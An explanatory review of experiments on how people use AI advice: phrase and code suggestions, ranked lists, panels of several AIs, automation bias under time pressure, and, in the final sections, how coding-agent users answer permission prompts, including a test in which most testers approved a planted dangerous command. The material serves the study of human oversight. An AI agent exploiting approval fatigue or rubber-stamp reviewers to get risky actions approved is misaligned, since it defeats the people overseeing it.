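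Eye-tracking research cited by Li and Feit (2026) in *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry* found that choosing a suggestion can take up to three times as long as pressing a key. If it takes three times as long, someone who has typed "ref" saves no time by accepting "refund", which needs only three more letters, but saves the time of up to six keystrokes by accepting "refrigerator". The actual saving is smaller because typists look at the list more often than they take a word from it, and they waste time when they look and find nothing useful.

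Li and Feit trained a simulated typist to decide when to look at suggestions and when to keep typing, then varied how often the suggestions were right. As accuracy rose, the simulated typist used the suggestions more, but it also relied on them too much and failed more often. The best balance came at an accuracy of 60% to 70%. This is a prediction about typing rather than a measurement of people, and a different penalty for errors could shift that range. It suggests that a more accurate AI system may not reduce the time people waste on its proposals, because they may also consult it more often.

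The drawback of showing several proposals at once is clearer in an experiment on writing emails. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition* (2021), Buschek, Zürn and Eiband had 156 people write four short emails each, with zero, one, three or six suggestions on the screen at a time. The suggestions were up to four words long and came from GPT-2, a language model far weaker than current ones. Each person worked with every number of suggestions, and the researchers balanced the order.

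| | None | One | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to choose an accepted suggestion | – | 2.4 s | 4.0 s | 5.5 s |
| Lists from which people accepted something | – | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Accepted suggestions that people then edited | – | 26% | 20% | 18% |
| Time to write the email | 196 s | 188 s | 209 s | 247 s |

Going from one suggestion to three added about 0.8 seconds per extra suggestion, and going from three to six added about 0.5, so the time grew more slowly than the number of suggestions. It still grew faster than a logarithm, by 1.0 second per bit over the first step and 1.5 over the second. Both figures are at least five times Hick's steep slope. People were evidently reading at least part of the list, and those who used the keyboard also had to press an arrow key more often to reach the lower suggestions.

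These times cover only the lists from which people accepted a suggestion. People accepted about eight suggestions per email, so the extra three seconds for choosing from six instead of one would account for roughly 25 of the 59 seconds added to the whole email. They may have spent much of the rest reading lists that they then ignored. With six suggestions, they accepted nothing from about four lists in five, although they may not have looked at every one of those lists.

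With the extra time, people found phrases that suited them better, since they accepted more suggestions and edited less. Showing more suggestions raised acceptance significantly more among non-native English speakers, who have more to gain from seeing six phrases if they struggle to find one. With a single suggestion, non-native speakers took 215 seconds per email, compared with 234 without any, while native speakers took 148 seconds instead of 140, but neither difference was reliable.

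Buschek and colleagues also found that the suggestions affected what people wrote. In the birthday emails, phrases such as "have a lovely day" were 14 times as common when people wrote without suggestions. A writer who picks the best of six stock phrases may never think of a more personal one, and measuring time and edits doesn't capture that loss.

### Checking suggested code

A writer can see at once whether a short phrase fits, but code takes more checking because it can look right and still fail. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), 21 programmers each spent about 12 minutes on a task with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type. They then watched recordings of their own sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each moment.

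Checking suggestions took up 22.4% of the session on average, more than any other activity. Writing new code took 14%. Activities specific to Copilot (checking suggestions, editing them, waiting for them, and writing instructions to get better ones) took up just over half the time.

Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion before properly checking it, for example to see it with the usual colour highlighting or to wait for the lines that followed. These decisions looked fast, with an average of 3.3 seconds of checking before acceptance. When Mozannar and colleagues included checking after acceptance, the average rose to 15.2 seconds. A few long checks pull up that average, but the median also rose, from 2.0 to 6.5 seconds. Even when programmers had checked a suggestion before accepting it, including later checks raised the average from 4.0 to 7.0 seconds.

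Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without fully checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. A company that recorded only clicks would therefore underestimate the time spent on each suggestion and overestimate how many were good enough to keep.

The suggestions that programmers accepted before checking averaged about 76 characters, roughly one long line. If a suggestion that short takes 15 seconds to check, 20 seconds is not much time for a whole reply to a customer. However, the programmers all worked for one organisation, and 11 had never used Copilot before, so experienced users might be quicker.

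Checking can take a fifth of a session and still be worthwhile if writing the code would have taken longer. The experiment could not test this because it had no group without Copilot. Mozannar and colleagues cite two other experiments. In one, 95 people were asked to write a web server, and those with Copilot took 55.8% less time. The other, with 24 people, found no significant difference.

Copilot displayed one suggestion at a time, and programmers could page through three at most, so the results measure the time spent on each suggestion, not on a choice among several. They used a version from August 2022, so the exact times are out of date, but review time still grows with the number of options in any system that offers complete alternatives. If an AI system writes three versions of a program change and each needs ten minutes of review, choosing carefully takes half an hour. Automatic tests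 can shorten this by eliminating some versions before anyone reads them.

### When a better best candidate is worth the checking

More proposals help because the best of ten is usually better than the best of two. Suppose each of the complaint worker's drafts has a 50% chance of being usable, independently of the others, and quality follows a bell curve. The third column gives the quality of the best draft in standard deviations above the average. A draft at +1 is better than about 84% of drafts.

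| Drafts | Chance that at least one is usable | Average quality of the best draft | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 20 s |
| 2 | 75% | +0.56 | 40 s |
| 3 | 88% | +0.85 | 60 s |
| 5 | 97% | +1.16 | 100 s |
| 10 | 99.9% | +1.54 | 200 s |

Each extra draft adds 20 seconds of checking but saves less time than the one before. If a usable draft saves the worker two minutes of writing, the second draft saves 30 seconds on average, which is more than the time it takes to check. The third saves only 15 seconds, so if she always checks every draft, she should ask for two.

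A worker with ten drafts to choose from can save time by stopping at the first usable one. She would check about two on average, which takes 40 seconds instead of the 200 needed to check all ten. Klein's fire officers similarly considered options one at a time until one seemed to work. The worker may miss a much better draft further down, which matters little for a routine apology but could matter a great deal for a building plan.

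Both calculations assume that she recognises every bad draft. If she misses the fault in one bad draft out of five, and writes her own correct reply when she rejects every draft, the results change as follows.

| Drafts available | Sends a good draft | Sends a faulty draft | Writes her own reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| 10 | 83% | 17% | Almost never |

The extra drafts save her a lot of writing, but they raise the share of faulty replies from 10% to about 17%, because each one gives her another chance to accept a faulty draft. Time pressure would make this worse. If she has only a minute to choose among ten drafts, she has six seconds for each and will probably miss more than one fault in five. In the race model, too, accuracy falls as the number of options grows if people can't require more evidence before choosing.

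Drafts from one AI system are also unlikely to be independent. If the system has no record that the shop has already refunded the customer, all ten drafts may promise a second refund, and the extra nine add reading without protecting against the error. Variety can matter more than the number of drafts, and some products are designed to provide it. According to Buschek and colleagues, Google's Smart Reply offers two or three short answers to an email and ensures that they include both a positive and a negative one.

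### Ranked lists

An AI system can also rank its proposals from most to least promising, which lowers the entropy of the choice. If ten drafts are equally likely to be the right one, the entropy is 3.3 bits. If the top draft is right 70% of the time and the other nine share the remaining 30% equally, the entropy is 1.8 bits. At Hick's slope, this reduction would save the worker 0.3 seconds.

The much larger saving comes from checking fewer drafts. If exactly one draft is right and the worker checks from the top until she finds it, she needs an average of 5.5 checks in a random list and 2.5 in the ranked one. At 20 seconds per check, the ranking saves an average of one minute. Sending the top draft unchecked would save more time, but three replies in ten would be wrong.

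People tend to choose from the top of a list. In Buschek and colleagues' experiment, writers shown lists of three phrases accepted the first phrase 7.3% of the time, the second 5.6% and the third 4.0%. In lists of six, the rate fell from 5.8% for the first phrase to 1.6% for each of the last two.

These figures can't show how much of the preference came from position alone. GPT-2 listed its phrases in order of likelihood, so the first was often the best fit. It was also the easiest to accept from the keyboard, because writers only had to press tab once, but needed the arrow keys to reach the others. To separate the causes, researchers could shuffle the order for some writers and keep everything else the same. If those writers still favoured the first phrase, its position would explain their preference.

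Favouring the top item isn't necessarily a mistake, since in a good ranking it is the most likely to be right. But when the ranking is right on ordinary complaints, the worker learns to check the first draft lightly, like the inspector who expected every part to be sound. She is then less likely to notice an unusual complaint for which the ranking is wrong.

### Advice from several AIs

A system can show what several different AIs recommend instead of ranking its own proposals. If the AIs agree, a person might need to do less checking. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested this in *More Isn't Always Better* with 348 people in Japan. Each person made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again.

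Participants first gave their own answer, and were right 64% of the time on average. They then read the advice of one, three or five AIs, each with a short explanation, and could change their answer. The AIs were decision trees, a simple kind of statistical model, and each was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases. A language model, GPT-4o, put the trees' reasoning into words. The advice appeared one AI at a time, and participants had to answer a question about each explanation before moving on.

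People made more accurate decisions with three AIs than with one in two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% in the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% in the dating task. The number of AIs made no significant difference in the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task. But each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a small gain, and the result for five AIs in the dating task was close to significant.

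If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time, and with five AIs it is right 84% of the time. The trees in these panels were trained on the same 500 cases and probably shared many mistakes, so their majority would have been right less often than this, and the fourth and fifth AIs would have added less.

Participants followed unanimous panels much more readily than divided ones, with both good and bad results. The table covers cases where a participant's first answer differed from that of a three-AI majority.

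| | Changed a wrong answer when the majority was right | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income, all three agreed | 90% | 21% |
| Income, two against one | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending, all three agreed | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending, two against one | 31% | 75% |
| Dating, all three agreed | 59% | 32% |
| Dating, two against one | 37% | 65% |

When all three AIs were wrong about someone's income, participants who had started with the right answer abandoned it about four times in five. This overreliance can result from a sensible policy. Three independent AIs that are each 70% accurate are right 93% of the time when they agree, so a person who is right 64% of the time should usually follow them. A person who does so will give up some correct answers and can't tell from the AIs' agreement which ones.

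Tsuchiya and Baba argue that social pressure also played a part. Some participants wrote that they had felt obliged to go along with the majority, or that repeated similar opinions had put pressure on them. The statistical support is weaker, since only three of the 18 correlations between reliance on the majority and feeling pressured or finding the AIs intelligent were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change accuracy or reliance, though social pressure might be expected to grow when advisers seem more human.

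Having one of five AIs disagree with the rest made participants less likely to switch to the majority's answer. When predicting reoffending, participants who initially disagreed with the majority switched 67% of the time if the AIs were unanimous and 38% of the time if one dissented. The rate fell from 65% to 42% in the dating task and from 88% to 74% in the income task, though the drop in the income task could have been due to chance.

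When five AIs split three to two, advice no longer improved accuracy in any of the tasks, and participants became less confident in two of them. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and too much information. Such a split also provides less information than it seems to. If advisers are equally accurate and independent, only the size of the majority's lead matters, as with the inspector's gauge. A three-to-two majority has a lead of one, so it is right 70% of the time, the same as a single AI, even though the participant has read five explanations.

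## Experiments on using AI advice under a time limit

A refund worker with three seconds left and an unread order history can accept whatever the AI system proposes. If the worker would otherwise have to guess, and the system is usually right, accepting its advice saves time and prevents errors. But the worker may accept a refund that a few more seconds of reading would have shown to be a mistake. Experiments with AI advice and time limits have found both effects, sometimes in the same people.

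### When it makes sense to rely on the AI more

Suppose an AI system is right in 70% of cases. A worker follows it without checking in a proportion r of cases, chosen at random, and decides the rest alone with accuracy h:

accuracy = r × 0.70 + (1 − r) × h

The table compares a worker who has enough time and is 80% accurate alone with one who is hurried and only 60% accurate alone.

| Cases in which the worker follows the AI | Accuracy with enough time | Accuracy when hurried | AI errors accepted per 100 cases |
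|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78% | 62% | 6 |
| 50% | 75% | 65% | 15 |
| 80% | 72% | 68% | 24 |

Relying more on the AI makes the unhurried worker less accurate and the hurried one more accurate, although both accept four times as many AI errors. Overreliance can therefore rise while overall accuracy improves, and a study that counts only accepted errors can't show whether people would have done better alone. The advice recovers only part of the accuracy lost to time pressure, since the hurried worker never exceeds 70%, however much they rely on it.

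Real workers are selective about when they follow the AI. A worker who follows it mainly on cases they find confusing can do better than either the worker or the AI alone, as long as the AI isn't prone to errors on the same cases.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether an AI gave people correct or faulty advice to test the effect of its accuracy. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports more than 1,300 participants across three experiments, one of which added time pressure. Accurate advice offset some of the harm from hurrying, while faulty advice made people less accurate with or without time pressure. Using the AI also made people more confident, even after errors, so their confidence would have been a poor guide to whether to follow its advice.

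### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 28 specialists, nearly all of them pathologists. They estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells, which helps determine whether a genetic test on the sample will be reliable. They judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on many of the others.

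The table shows how far the specialists' estimates were from the correct percentage, on average.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| With the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |

Hurried specialists with the AI were more accurate than unhurried specialists without it. But everyone used the AI in the second round, so seeing the images again may explain part of the improvement. The countdown also seemed to reduce accuracy less when specialists had the AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

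Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias by counting "negative consultations", in which wrong advice overturns a correct judgment. They used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. A case counted if the specialist's first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold, but the AI's estimate and the specialist's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 judgments, or about 7%. The AI's advice corrected a wrong judgment in 29 cases, so it caused more errors at the threshold than it corrected, even though the average estimate improved.

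Negative consultations were equally common with and without the countdown, occurring in 19 of 280 judgments in each condition. They seemed more severe under time pressure, with final estimates 27.8 points off, compared with 19.4 without the countdown. But the errors varied so much within each set of 19 cases that chance could easily explain the difference, which the researchers didn't test statistically. With so few cases, they could also have missed a moderate rise in frequency.

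Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, analysed the same experiment again to see how strongly the AI's estimates influenced the specialists. For each image, they calculated:

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − I| + |F − A|)

Here, I is the specialist's initial estimate, A is the AI's estimate and F is the specialist's final estimate. Reliance is 0 if the specialist keeps their initial estimate and 1 if they adopt the AI's. For example, a specialist who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a reliance of 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

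This measure also counts changes that have nothing to do with the AI. A specialist who ignores the advice but happens to say 45% the second time scores 0.25, and one who moves away from the advice to 20% scores 0.33. If the countdown made estimates more erratic, measured reliance could rise even if the AI had no more influence.

A second analysis avoids part of this problem by estimating how much weight the AI's figure had in the final estimates, which rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure. But the specialists and the AI judged the same tissue, so their estimates would tend to agree even if the specialists had never seen the advice. A comparison group that judged the images twice without the AI would have shown how much of the apparent reliance came from this agreement.

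Even if the increase is real, it may have been sensible. When two estimates have independent errors, the most accurate average weights each in inverse proportion to the square of its typical error. If the AI was as accurate as the unhurried specialists, its ideal weight would be 0.50 without the countdown and 0.56 with it, because hurrying made the specialists' estimates worse. The AI's real accuracy may have been different, but an increase of 0.06 is not necessarily a bias.

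More experienced specialists relied on the AI less. The model predicts that reliance is about 0.18 lower among specialists with more than 15 years of experience than among those with less than five, three times the difference the countdown made. However, only two specialists had less than five years of experience.

### Logic puzzles against a timer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues gave people puzzles in which they used a list of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. The best medicine scored one point, a second-best one that worked but treated fewer symptoms scored half a point, and a wrong one scored nothing. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so anyone who always followed it would score 70% of the possible points.

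Some people solved the puzzles without AI. Others saw an AI's recommendation and a short explanation, either along with the puzzle or only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. Another group got a random mix of all three conditions. People under time pressure saw a timer count down from a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, but they could still answer after it ran out.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute periods with and without timers. Those who had worked with a timer stayed fast after it disappeared, so the two conditions were hard to compare. In the second experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with or without timers.

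| Help from the AI | Score, no timer → timer | Seconds per puzzle | Imperfect advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mix | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

People who saw the advice with the puzzle became significantly more overreliant under time pressure, but their average score fell by only three points, compared with 15 points without the AI. Hurried people working alone scored far worse than the AI, so relying on it was reasonable. Those who saw the advice still scored slightly better than if they had always followed it, which suggests that they caught some of its mistakes.

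Swaroop and colleagues then divided the participants who had AI advice into two equal groups by how often they accepted imperfect advice. Under time pressure, the less reliant group scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI. The more reliant group scored higher than people without AI, but not reliably higher than the AI alone.

This comparison is partly circular, because people who accept less bad advice will usually score higher. The researchers therefore also sorted people by their first ten minutes and scored them on their last ten, and found the same pattern under time pressure. This is better evidence that people differ in how they use advice, but it doesn't explain why. Personality questionnaires didn't significantly predict who would overrely. Swaroop and colleagues also report that overreliers answered faster, but their correlation of −0.04 is far too weak to match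 the highly significant p-value they give.

### Luggage, drones and software

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether time pressure makes people rely on automation more. Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to check X-ray images of luggage. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, cite this study as a sign of overreliance, because participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as an example of people relying less on automation when time was short. Both descriptions can be true, because people can accept many wrong recommendations without accepting more of them when they hurry.

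Salatino and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024) in which people accepted or rejected automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. Participants noticed fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

The effect of a time limit may depend on when it applies. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Cao and co-workers separately limited the time people had to give a first answer and the time they had to revise it after seeing AI advice. Less time for the first answer didn't consistently increase reliance on the AI, while less time for revising usually reduced it. People can save time by keeping an answer they already have, or by taking the AI's if they have none.

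Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Participants acted as drone operators and had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. A third kind was morally difficult because attacking could harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops.

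The researchers expected the shorter limit to increase overreliance and so change people's decisions, but their results don't support this. Participants attacked in 96% of the clearly justified cases, 2% of the clearly wrong ones and 60% of the difficult ones. Scenario type is the only factor the researchers report as affecting these decisions. They don't report how often participants agreed with the AI, so it's unclear whether reliance changed.

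Participants did feel less responsible for their decisions with the AI. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average responsibility rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it. Ratings were also slightly lower with a 4-second limit than with a 15-second one. Salatino and colleagues link the lower ratings to overreliance, but a person can feel less responsible for a decision without having followed the AI.

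In longer tasks, people can ask an AI for help many times and use its answers in different ways. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 40 freelance developers to build web applications in either one hour or four, using any AI tools they liked. The researchers recorded each developer's work as a series of steps, and a language model estimated how many steps the developer would have needed without AI. The offloading score is the share of those estimated steps that AI saved, so a developer who took 150 steps instead of an estimated 250 would score 0.40.

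The average reliance score was 0.45 with the one-hour limit and 0.31 with the four-hour limit (p = 0.018). Developers with less time also reused the AI's output directly in 26% of their interactions, compared with 12% for the others, and rejected it less often. But the researchers designed the study to validate the score, assuming that time pressure increases reliance. Several older measures, including the share of AI-written code in the final program, showed no significant difference. The study therefore suggests that hurried developers delegate more, but it doesn't show that their programs were worse.

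### Time pressure and stakes

Deadlines and penalties for errors are both often called "pressure", but they can have opposite effects on decision speed. In drift-diffusion terms, a deadline lowers the decision threshold, while a larger penalty for errors raises it. The 2025 revision of *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) describes an experiment that compared the two. In it, 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They gave an answer, saw an AI's opinion and then gave a final answer.

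Each person judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes. In the ordinary scheme, a correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus. In another, people also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. In the timed scheme, they earned the bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. One likely reason is that people can barely tell these reviews apart (about 55% accuracy in earlier research), and Haduong and Smith chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half.

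The time limit reduced accuracy. People took about 20 seconds per review instead of 30, so they hurried more than the limit required. One participant wrote about the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

Under the time limit, participants who also saw explanations of the advice corrected fewer of their own mistakes when the AI was right and abandoned more correct answers when it was wrong. They seem to have become less able to tell good advice from bad, although neither change was statistically reliable. Greater reliance on the AI doesn't fully explain these results, because it would have led participants to correct more of their mistakes.

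People in this experiment had to choose an answer, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people decline in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the AI they used nearly always got these wrong. In the first two experiments, people said they didn't know 36% and 44% of the time without AI, and 6% and 3% of the time when they could ask it.

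The next three experiments varied the stakes. Some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules explained once | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Reminder before each question | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
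| Reminder, and AI advice shown automatically | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

Combined with reminders, the payments made people with AI decline more often, though still far less often than people without it. The payments also made people ask the AI for help less often and raised their accuracy, from 11% to 16% in the second of these experiments. People without AI were right about 27% of the time, so even those with money at stake would have done better to ignore the AI.

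Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so these figures don't show how much AI advice harms accuracy in general. The drop in "I don't know" answers may be more relevant to work with a time limit. If the refund worker had a third button for sending doubtful claims to a supervisor, they might rarely use it once an AI proposal was on the screen.

*Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, 2026) is a trial in which 400 people are due to count objects in images under a time limit, with advice from an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. Each correct answer earns 25 cents, and each error costs 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents. The registration, last updated on 15 September 2026, lists the trial as ongoing, with data collection due to end on 7 October, and includes no results. The trial varies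 the penalty but not the time limit, so it can show how people respond to stakes under time pressure, but not the effect of the time pressure itself.

### What it costs to slow people down

Making people give their own answer before they see the AI's can reduce overreliance. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, this reduced the share of imperfect advice that hurried people accepted from 59% to 44%. But people took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, and their average score was only two points higher, which could be due to chance. At those speeds, a person would finish about 22 puzzles in 20 minutes instead of 29, and earn about 17 points instead of 22.

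Delaying advice may be more worthwhile for some people and puzzles than for others. Among overreliers who received a random mix of help, the average score on hard puzzles was 70% when the advice came after a first answer and 55% when it came with the puzzle. The delay did not significantly improve the less reliant group's accuracy. Under time pressure, participants in the mixed condition took 66 seconds on a puzzle with delayed advice and 43 seconds on one with immediate advice. Swaroop and colleagues looked for these differences after collecting the data, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

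A time limit can lower accuracy even when advice is delayed, as it did in Haduong and Smith's experiment, where everyone answered before seeing the AI's opinion. The amount of time that delayed advice adds varies between tasks. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Fogliato and co-workers in which people took about as long with delayed advice as with immediate advice.

A system can also make people wait for the advice without asking them for an answer first. According to Haduong and Smith, Rastogi and co-workers (2022) found that such a pause reduced anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first information one receives. Swaroop and colleagues report that more time for the task also reduced anchoring in Rastogi's research.

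The effect of a pause depends on what people do while they wait. If a refund worker has to process 360 claims an hour, a five-second pause before each AI proposal takes up half of the hour. A worker who reads the order history during the pause loses little time, but one who just waits has only five seconds left to check each proposal and may end up relying on the AI more than before.

An employer could instead keep the total time the same and give more of it to cases where the AI is unsure. Suppose a worker has 1,000 seconds to check 100 claims. The AI is sure about 80 claims and gets 4 of those wrong. It is unsure about the other 20 and gets 8 of those wrong. Assume the worker catches 10% of errors with 5 seconds per claim, 30% with 10 seconds and 80% with 30 seconds, and never overturns the AI's proposal when it is correct.

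| | Errors left if the AI's confidence is informative | Errors left if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds for every claim | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 5 seconds if the AI is sure, 30 if unsure | 5.2 | 9.1 |

In the last column, the same 12 errors are spread evenly over all 100 claims, so the AI's confidence doesn't help locate them. Shifting time towards the unsure cases then leaves slightly more errors than spending the same time on every claim. Even when the AI's confidence is informative, the worker catches fewer of the errors in claims the AI is sure about, because those claims get only five seconds each. This matters most if those errors are the most serious.

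## How people answer approval requests from AI agents

An AI agent can issue a refund, send emails, edit files and run programs itself, whereas a worker still has to issue a refund that an AI system only proposes. Many agents therefore show an approval prompt so that a person can allow or deny an action before the agent takes it. Most of the evidence on how people respond comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's computer.

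### What an approval prompt shows

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the AI company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally needed the user's approval by default for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). In mid-2026, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. Four relied on frequent approval prompts at least some of the time.

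A coding agent's approval prompt usually shows the command but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Users would have to read the file to know what they were approving.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) points out that one task, such as reorganising a program's login code, can trigger dozens of approval prompts. Anthropic says that users make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Answering 200 prompts would take less than seven minutes at two seconds each, 50 minutes at 15 seconds, and an hour and 40 minutes at 30 seconds. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. Over a five-day week, that is four hours a day, so 200 daily prompts would arrive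 every 72 seconds on average.

Approval requests have no deadline, because the agent waits for as long as the user takes, but they still create time pressure because waiting delays the user's work. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer said that prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

### What users approve

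Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. When the agent instead presented plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them.

Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed whole programming languages, which is almost as broad because a program can run other commands. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

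Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so people may be less careful than the figures suggest. One interviewee reported often approving requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Another, with three hours to finish a task, said, "I'm not going to read anything."

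### What an approval rate can show

A careful person approves nearly everything if nearly every request is harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. In the table, two hypothetical reviewers each answer 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful.

| | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 9 of 10 | 21 of 990 | 97% |
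| Careless reviewer | 1 of 10 | 29 of 990 | 97% |

Both reviewers have the same approval rate, but the careless one lets through nine harmful actions and the careful one lets through one. The share of harmful requests that a person catches matters more than the approval rate, which can at most set an upper limit on that share. If 10% of requests are harmful, people who reject 3% of all requests can catch at most three in ten of the harmful ones. If only 1% are harmful, they could be catching all of them. Anthropic considers most prompts safe and routine but gives no figure for the share that are harmful.

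The rise from 93% to 97% is equally hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests. The mix of users who still saw prompts may also have changed, since some had switched to automatic approval.

For the same reason, the gap between plans and single actions doesn't prove that people review plans better. A user may reject a safe plan because it is incomplete or because they prefer another approach. A plan also probably gives people more to object to than a command to list the files in a folder. But the 39% shows that Claude Code users don't approve everything the agent proposes.

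### The experiment with one dangerous command

Researchers can measure how many harmful requests people catch only if they know which requests are harmful. Anthropic had an outside research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing harmful ran.

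Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command they were shown. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

With this many testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, so chance doesn't explain the low average. It is less certain how far the result applies to ordinary work. Anthropic published it to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that people did badly. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or report how often testers rejected harmless ones. If they rejected 3% of harmless commands, as ordinary users do, then rejecting 5% of dangerous ones after 50 prompts would mean they were barely distinguishing between the two.

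The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. Someone who would never let an agent wipe their own disk might reasonably not mind if it wiped a test machine. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful, but they didn't know the study was about permissions.

Each tester also saw only one planted command. This gives a good estimate of the average catch rate, but can't show whether everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven or whether one person in seven catches nearly all of them. An employer would need to help everyone in the first case, but might only need to choose the right reviewers in the second.

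### Habituation, rarity, stakes and hurry

Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after many prompts. Psychologists use the term habituation for the loss of response to a repeated signal. It is one of at least four possible reasons testers missed the commands.

| Possible reason | Could it explain the low rate early on? | Could it explain the later fall? | What an experiment would have to vary |
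|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation to prompts | Only if testers already had the habit | Yes | The number of earlier prompts |
| Harm is rare | Yes | Yes, as testers see more harmless prompts | The share of harmful prompts |
| Low stakes | Yes | Probably not alone | The cost of an error |
| Hurry | Yes | Yes, if testers wanted to finish | The time allowed or the reward for speed |

The experiment can't separate these reasons, because every harmless prompt gives a tester both more practice at clicking "approve" and more evidence that the next prompt will be harmless. This evidence causes the same shift in starting point that made the factory inspector miss defective parts, and the shift can occur even in someone who is still paying attention. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving everyone the same number of prompts and varying how many are harmful.

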